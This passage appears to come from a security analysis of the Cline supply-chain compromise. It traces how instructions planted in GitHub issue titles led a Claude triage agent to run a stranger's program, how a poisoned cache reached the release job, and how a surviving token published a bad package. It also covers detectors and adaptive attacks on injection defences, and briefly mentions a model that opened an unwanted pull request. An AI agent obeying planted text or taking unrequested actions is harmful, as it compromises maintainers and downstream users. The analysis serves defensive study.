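Khan demonstrated the first part of the attack in a copy of Cline's repository. He opened issues with planted instructions, and each time Claude installed the program he had prepared. He didn't continue the attack through to a release.

Somebody certainly exploited the last part, since the unauthorised package existed and Cline has confirmed which token was used to publish it. There is also some evidence that the middle part was exploited. Between 31 January and 3 February, several of Cline's nightly jobs failed in a way that Khan recognised from a tool he had written to demonstrate cache poisoning.

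The attacker's entry point is inferred, though the inference is a good one. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* describes a deleted issue, recovered from a public archive, whose title contained instructions for Claude. *Raptor Finds Root Cause of Cline’s Supply-Chain Compromise* dates the issue to 28 January, three days before the first traces in the cache, and calls it the "confirmed" way in. It argues that the attacker had found Khan's publicly visible test and copied its wording.

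The issue proves that someone tried this route, but not, by itself, that the agent obeyed. Other accounts are more cautious. Khan called the entry point unclear when he published, before anyone had recovered the issue. Rizwan describes only what an attacker "could" have done, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* says that someone "reportedly" exploited the workflow. mbgsec's *Claude Code transcript* (2026), which records an AI model drafting a report on the case, leaves open whether the person who opened the issue also published the package. In the transcript, the user warns the model that an address it had linked to the attacker might be an example from Khan's post.

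Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) states that someone exploited "the same flaw" eight days after Khan's disclosure. This can't be quite right, because Cline had removed the workflow by then and only the stolen token still worked.

| Step | Boundary crossed | Control that would have stopped it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger's title enters the prompt | From anyone with a GitHub account to the agent | Start the agent only for people with write access | The recovered issue shows an attempt |
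| The agent runs the stranger's program | From text to commands on the runner | Give the triage agent no shell | Demonstrated in a copy; inferred for Cline |
| Altered packages enter the release job | From a job with few rights to one with many | Never load a shared cache in a release job | Traces in the nightly jobs |
| The program takes a token that can publish real releases | From test versions to the real product | Publish test versions under another name, with their own token | Inferred from the token's later use |
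| The token survives the clean-up | From a known leak to continued access | Try the old token after revoking it | Confirmed by Cline |
| The altered package reaches users | From the registry to their machines | Wait a day before installing new releases | Exploited on 17 February |

Any one of these controls would have been enough, although the fourth would still have let the thief publish a bad test version. The third is probably the most useful because it also works when no AI is involved. Lupin & Holmes' *TanStack Compromised* (2026) examines the May attack on TanStack, which also went through a shared cache. Cline could have removed its triage agent in January and still been vulnerable to a similar attack.

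Cline has since stopped using caches in its publishing workflows and replaced its long-lived npm token with a short-lived one that npm issues to the release workflow. Using a short-lived token removes the risk of a forgotten long-lived one, but it doesn't protect the release job from code already running inside it. SafeDep's *Mini Shai-Hulud Strikes Again* describes malware that used a pipeline's identity to obtain publishing tokens.

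Reading security reports promptly is another control, but it isn't in the table because it doesn't belong to any single step. If somebody at Cline had read Khan's report in the first week of January, the company could have closed the route before the first known sign of an attack.

GitHub's advisory rates the incident as low severity, and Cline's audit found no unauthorised versions of its editor extensions. The rating fits what happened but understates what the thief could have done. Until 9 February, the release job also held tokens that could publish those extensions, which have had more than five million installs, and many developers receive extension updates automatically.

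### Multiplying the chances

If an attack has to cross all six boundaries, they seem to offer a lot of protection, because multiplying the chances of crossing each one usually gives a very small number.

Take a large company that runs 26,000 agent sessions a year, or about 100 per working day. All the figures that follow are illustrative. Suppose that a hostile text reaches 1% of sessions, that the agent obeys it 2% of the time, and that in half of those cases an exit is open through which the attack can do harm. The chance of a successful attack in any one session is

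0.01 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.0001,

or 1 in 10,000. Over 26,000 sessions the company should expect 2.6 successes a year, with a 93% chance of at least one.

If the company narrows the agent's credential so that nine in ten of these successes can do no harm, the expected number of harmful ones falls to 0.26 a year, or about one every four years. That change takes an afternoon. A model that obeys 0.2% of the time instead of 2% would bring the same improvement, but the company can't order one.

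The payments company, with its 2,500 sessions, would expect 0.25 successes a year before narrowing the credential and 0.025 afterwards. These figures may make the company feel safer than it should, because its support system passes on customers' emails. The share of its sessions that contain a stranger's text, which is the first number in the multiplication, may therefore be far above average. It is also the number that a stranger can most easily change.

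### When two checks fail together

Multiplying the steps' failure rates gives the right answer only if each rate is measured on the attacks that got past the earlier steps. People often use the average rate across all attacks instead, which is correct only if the failures are independent.

Suppose the large company adds a detector, an AI model that reviews the agent's output and blocks anything suspicious. In tests, the detector misses 10% of attacks. If its mistakes are independent of the agent's, it cuts the expected number from 2.6 to 0.26, as much as the narrow credential did. But if it uses the same model as the agent, as GitHub's threat detection does by default, and misses 80% of the attacks that fooled the agent, the expected number falls only to 2.08.

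Both miss rates can be true of the same detector. Here is what 1,000 attacks might look like:

| | Agent obeys | Agent ignores it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector catches it | 4 | 896 | 900 |
| Detector misses it | 16 | 84 | 100 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The detector catches 900 of the 1,000 attacks, so its 10% miss rate is accurate. But 980 of the 1,000 would have failed without the detector, and it catches only four of the 20 that would have succeeded. A company that wants to know how much a detector adds should therefore test it on attacks that have already fooled the agent, and few vendors will have a catch rate for those.

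With the narrow credential as well, the total is about 0.21 a year. The credential accounts for nearly all of the improvement because its limits don't depend on the model. The company still can't count on the full factor of ten, because an attacker who knows which permissions remain will target them.

Two checks in Cline's clean-up failed together, and neither involved an AI. After deleting a token, staff looked at npm's management page for the organisation, which showed no active tokens. The exposed token didn't appear on that page, so the page could not show whether they had deleted the right one. On 10 February an anonymous person told Khan that they had working npm and OpenVSX credentials for Cline. Khan told Cline, which replied the next day that it had revoked everything. Cline's staff now test the old credential itself.

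Attackers can also adapt to a defence. Willison's *New prompt injection papers* (2025) summarises a study in which 14 researchers, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks. Most of the defences had reportedly let through almost no attacks when first tested. When the researchers could keep adjusting their attacks, they beat most of the defences more than 90% of the time. One filter that had stopped every fixed attack let through 90% of the adjusted ones. A 10% miss rate measured on a fixed list of attacks may therefore be a poor guide to how often an attacker who can try again will succeed.

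The 2% for obedience has a similar problem, because it could mean that every attack works one time in 50 or that one attack in 50 works every time. GitInject's all-or-nothing results, like Khan's, suggest that the second is often closer to the truth. In that case the successes won't be spread evenly over the years, because an attacker who finds a wording that works can reuse it.

The multiplication is still a reasonable way to compare two safeguards and to find the number that matters most, but it is much less reliable as a forecast of how many attacks will succeed.

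### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Nobody knows these probabilities well, so two rules of thumb avoid using them. Under both, the organisation checks which abilities the agent has at the same time and takes one away.

The lethal trifecta is the combination of private data, untrusted content and outbound access. Willison's *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) warns that it allows data theft. Willison favours removing one of the three over filtering for attacks, because filter vendors typically claim to catch something like 95% of attacks, and in web security 95% is a failing grade. He notes that companies which fixed such flaws usually did so by blocking the outbound route. But a customer who combines tools from several sources can recreate the problem without noticing. Even a single tool can have all three, as GitHub's own MCP server did when it could read strangers' public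 issues, read private repositories and open pull requests that published what it had read.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea from theft to damage. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
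- [C] it can change something or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three, a person or some other reliable check should approve what the agent does. An agent may change its combination during a session. For example, it could browse the web without access to internal systems, then permanently lose its outside connection before it gets that access. By then it has read untrusted text, but it can no longer send anything out.

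Meta's example of a coding agent can access sensitive internal systems and make changes to them with little supervision. To keep untrustworthy input away from the agent, a filter allows in only data from approved authors.

### The payments company under both rules

The payments company's agent has all three properties under either rule, and it can't do its job without access to private data. Software Mansion, a consultancy that publishes a guide to working with coding agents, says the same is true of most coding agents.

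Under the trifecta, the company would do best to stop the agent from sending data out. This means blocking outside connections from the CI runner, in addition to using the short allowlist, the single-repository token and the test jobs without secrets. A planted instruction could still get the agent to read the fraud rules, but the agent could not send them outside the company.

This isn't enough to satisfy the Rule of Two, because the agent can still change the code. A person has to approve the change before it takes effect, which in practice means reviewing the pull request. Security therefore depends again on a reviewer who may be tired, and Meta itself warns that a design can follow the rule and still fail if the user confirms a warning without reading it.

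The company could instead split the job into two sessions. The first reads the customer's email but has no access to the repository, and it can only fill in a form with a currency code, the amount the customer expected and the amount received. Ordinary software checks that the first field is a real currency code and the other two are numbers. The second session uses the form to fix the code and never sees the email. For yen refunds, the form would contain everything the agent needs. Many bug reports don't fit on a form, however, and if the first session could write a free-text summary, the summary could carry a planted instruction to the second.

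Even the second session reads packages and error messages that strangers wrote, so a strict reading of [A] would rule out most real programming. The company would have to decide which of those sources to trust, and it might be wrong about one.

### What the rules miss

The main objection to the trifecta is that an attack can do harm without any data leaving. Suppose the email persuades the agent to remove the upper limit on yen refunds. The agent works with the network closed and opens an ordinary pull request, which a busy developer merges. Customers can then claim refunds larger than their payments. Willison concedes that the trifecta covers only data theft, and he welcomed Meta's version because it also covers changes the agent makes.

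Meta's diagram originally labelled every pair of properties "safe". Willison pointed out that an agent with untrusted input and the ability to change things can do damage even without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property [B] covers access to any sensitive system, not only private data, so an agent without [B] can change only things that don't matter, such as files in a tight sandbox. Meta changed the label to "lower risk".

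Ayzenberg's reply keeps the rule valid but makes it harder to apply. Cline's triage agent had [A] and [C], because it read titles written by strangers and could run commands. By Ayzenberg's definition it also had [B], access to a sensitive system, because the shared cache gave it a route to the release job. An engineer who didn't know how GitHub's cache works could easily have missed this. The source code was public, the token couldn't push, and the only secret in the job was a key for Anthropic's model service, so that key could have seemed to be the only sensitive thing within the agent's reach.

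mbgsec's commentary *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) welcomes firm limits of this kind but raises a separate problem, that of telling untrusted data from the rest. Meta's filter for approved authors would let the customer's email through, because the support worker posted it. Labels could follow the text from the support system into the issue, but only if every program on the way preserved them.

Meta describes the rule as a supplement to least privilege, and lists agents' own mistakes and excessive privileges among the risks that remain when it is followed. The model that opened a pull request OpenAI didn't want had read no hostile text, so blocking untrusted input wouldn't have prevented it.

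The Rule of Two also applies to one session at a time, whereas Cline's failure passed between jobs. The triage job handled strangers' text and could write to the cache. The release job didn't handle strangers' text directly, but it held the publishing tokens and could release software. Each job appeared to have only two of the rule's three properties, but the shared cache meant that together they had all three. A company applying the rule therefore has to count everything one job can leave for another, such as caches, branches, saved notes and instruction files. The payments company should first check whether the job that tests the agent's branches shares a cache with the job that deploys the payments service.
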